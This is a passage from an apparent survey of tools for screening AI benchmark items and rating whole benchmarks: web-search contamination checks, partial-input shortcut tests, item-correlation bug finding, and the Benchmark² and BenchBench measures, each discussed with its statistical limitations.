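The program first searches the web for each question and its correct answer, and a language model checks whether any page contains the item itself. The program then checks the item against 19 rules that educators use to write exam questions. For example, a question should have one correct answer, plausible wrong options, and options that all fit it grammatically.

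The program also runs a more careful partial-input test, in which three models receive only the answer options, choose an answer and guess the question. If they choose correctly but guess the wrong question, the program reports a shortcut. If they guess the question too, they may have used real knowledge. For instance, a model might infer from the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can that the question is about recycling.

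On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone, but the program found shortcuts in only 6%. The true share may be higher, because a model that has memorised an item could also reconstruct the question from its options, and the program would then count the item as free of shortcuts.

Balepur and colleagues compared the program's labels with human ones. Agreement beyond chance was 0.44 for online copies, 0.61 for shortcuts and 0.53 for writing errors. The program was right 86% of the time when it reported an online copy, but its other results imply that it found only about 56% of the items people had found online.

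They then ran the program on 12 benchmarks. Items copied from student exams appeared online more often than other items but broke fewer writing rules. Every HellaSwag item broke at least two rules, enough for educators to consider an item unacceptable in an exam.

The program also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. The benchmark's creators wrote the questions themselves, so most of these copies presumably appeared after they published it in 2021. A search on release day would have found few of them. Such a search can measure how much of a benchmark its makers copied from the web, but not how much of it other people will later post online.

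Ten models scored about 8 points lower on items with at least two writing errors than on the rest, though those items may also be harder for other reasons. Removing those items moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing random items did. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from third to first. It was also the best single judge of writing errors, so it probably helped decide which items to remove, and it may have rejected some because it had trouble interpreting them. Removing the items with online copies or shortcuts didn't change the ranking.

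A screening program can also check whether a repair has caused new problems. By the program's count, the answer options added in MMLU-Pro raised the share of items with more than one correct answer from 10% to 22%. One question asks how much an atomic number changes, and the options include both "zero" and "does not change". When Balepur and colleagues asked three language models to fix TruthfulQA's writing errors, more than half of the rewritten items contained a new one.

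The 19 writing rules don't cover every defect. A clearly worded version of the tank problem could pass all of them even if the answer key wrongly listed 9.4.

### Screening items from models' answers

That error would show up in models' answers. Suppose five models score 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 40% on the other items. The top three answer 2.67 to the tank problem, while the other two don't convert to kelvin and answer 9.4. The correlation between being marked correct on this item and the score on the others is 0.92 with the correct key and -0.92 if the key is 9.4.

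*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to find faulty items. It assumes that a model's total score captures everything about its ability. This implies that each item has the kind of curve Land and Bikel fitted, except that every curve starts at 0, levels off at 1 and is equally steep, so a stronger model always has a better chance of getting the item right. A model that gets one item right is therefore more likely to get another right, and no two items should have a negative correlation. The method ranks items by their average correlation with all the others, lowest first.

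Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. The highest rate of confirmed faults in any benchmark was 84%, or 42 of the 50 items. Earlier reviewers had found faults in 88 of 997 GSM8K problems, so 50 of those problems picked at random would include only four or five faulty ones. The confirmed faults include vague questions and scoring errors as well as wrong answer keys. In one Thai exam question, software had apparently misread the numeral 7 as a 3 and so removed the correct option. A Thai reader could have spotted this at release, but most users of the benchmark couldn't.

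Truong and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1 to find faults in the first 100 GSM8K problems, giving it the answer key and several models' answers. Of the problems it flagged, 98% were faulty. People found about 30 faulty problems in that set. In 28 of them, the fault could not be found by reading the question, because it was in one leaderboard's scoring program, which rejected answers such as "$7.00" when the answer key had 7.

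The method works better with more models and more varied ones, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. A designer with enough money could run that many before release, as they suggest. But if every model fails an item, that item's correlation with the others is undefined. The method will therefore work poorly on a new benchmark that is too hard for almost all models. Filtering for difficulty also makes wrong answer keys especially common in such benchmarks. The method can also flag a sound item that tests a different skill from the rest.

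### Rating whole benchmarks from their scores

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, used the results of 11 models to rate 15 benchmarks on three measures. The first is consistency, the average Kendall's tau between a benchmark's ranking of the models and the rankings from other benchmarks in the same field. Discriminability measures how far apart the scores are:

(standard deviation of scores / average score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart).

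The third measure, alignment, uses families of models that come in several sizes. An inversion occurs when a larger model fails an item that a smaller one in the same family gets right. Alignment is exp(−12 × inversion rate), so it equals 1 if there are no inversions. Here are five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Consistency | Discriminability | Alignment | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
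| AIME 2024 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| ARC | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MATH-500 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Social IQa | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

AIME 2024 has the highest combined score of all 15 benchmarks, which shows a problem with the measures. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and one lucky answer can put two models more than 2 points apart. Dividing by the average score also favours hard benchmarks. None of the measures detects contamination, although some AIME 2024 problems have leaked.

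Consistency can also mislead, because a benchmark gets a low score if it measures something useful that the others miss, and benchmarks with the same flaw can agree with one another. Social IQa's alignment score corresponds to an inversion in about 12% of comparisons, compared with 1% for ARC, but lucky guesses by small models can cause inversions even when the items are sound.

Qian and colleagues used their measures to select 35% of the items, and this subset ranked models much as the full benchmarks did. Three models that they hadn't used to choose the items changed rank by an average of one place out of 14. However, those three were small, medium and large versions of one model, so they were easy to rank. The test also didn't measure whether a benchmark with a good score will last.

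Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, looked at whether broken items go together with poor separation of models. They had language models write benchmarks in subjects such as medicine and mathematics, and other models answer the items. Checks by programs and language models removed about 11% of the 16,669 items as broken. Across the six main writers, the share of broken items had a correlation of -0.62 with how well the remaining items separated strong models from weak ones:

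| Writer | Broken items | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

With only six points, a correlation this strong would arise by chance almost one time in five, and it weakens to about -0.15 without GPT-5 mini. Zheng and colleagues measured discrimination after removing the broken items, so those items can't have directly caused the weaker separation. At most, the result suggests that models that write more broken items also write sound items that discriminate less well. It may not apply to benchmarks written by people.

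### When each tool becomes usable

| Tool | What it needs | Earliest realistic use |
|---|---|---|
| BetterBench, MEQA | Documentation, code and sample items | Release day |
| Agent checklist | Tasks, scoring code and trial runs | During development |
| BenchMarker | Items, answers and a web search | Before release |
| Fantastic Bugs | Answers from 60 to 80 models | Once models solve a fair share of the items |
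| Benchmark² | Answers from several model families, and scores on similar benchmarks | Once models solve a fair share of the items |

The tools that need models' answers are better for maintaining a benchmark than for predicting whether it will mislead. They can reveal errors that a reader would miss, as OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks did, but often only after people have started to rely on the scores.

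### Predictions recorded in advance

No published study appears to have recorded predictions about a group of benchmarks when they were released and checked them later. Akhtar and colleagues came closest with a statistical model meant to predict saturation from a benchmark's features, but they fitted and assessed it on the same 60 benchmarks.

*Proof of Time* (2026) tests a related kind of forecast. In 45 of its questions, language models predict later top scores on benchmarks, with October 2025 as the end date. Good forecasts would help predict saturation, but they wouldn't show whether the scores came from leaked items or tracked performance on real work.

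Some warnings have proved correct, such as those about SWE-bench's public source and SWE-Bench Pro's tests, but nobody has counted the warnings about benchmarks that turned out fine.

The BetterBench scores have been public since 2024, so an easy first step is to check whether the benchmarks with low scores have since done worse. But only 16 of the 24 benchmarks are for general-purpose models, and with a sample that small, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant. Some of the benchmarks, including MMLU, were also years old when BetterBench scored them.

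A proper test of whether ratings at release predict failure would need about 80 new benchmarks. If half of them got a poor rating, and 60% of those failed within two years compared with 30% of the others, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would also have to keep their ratings private until the end, because a poor rating could drive users away, and a benchmark that few people use is less likely to leak.
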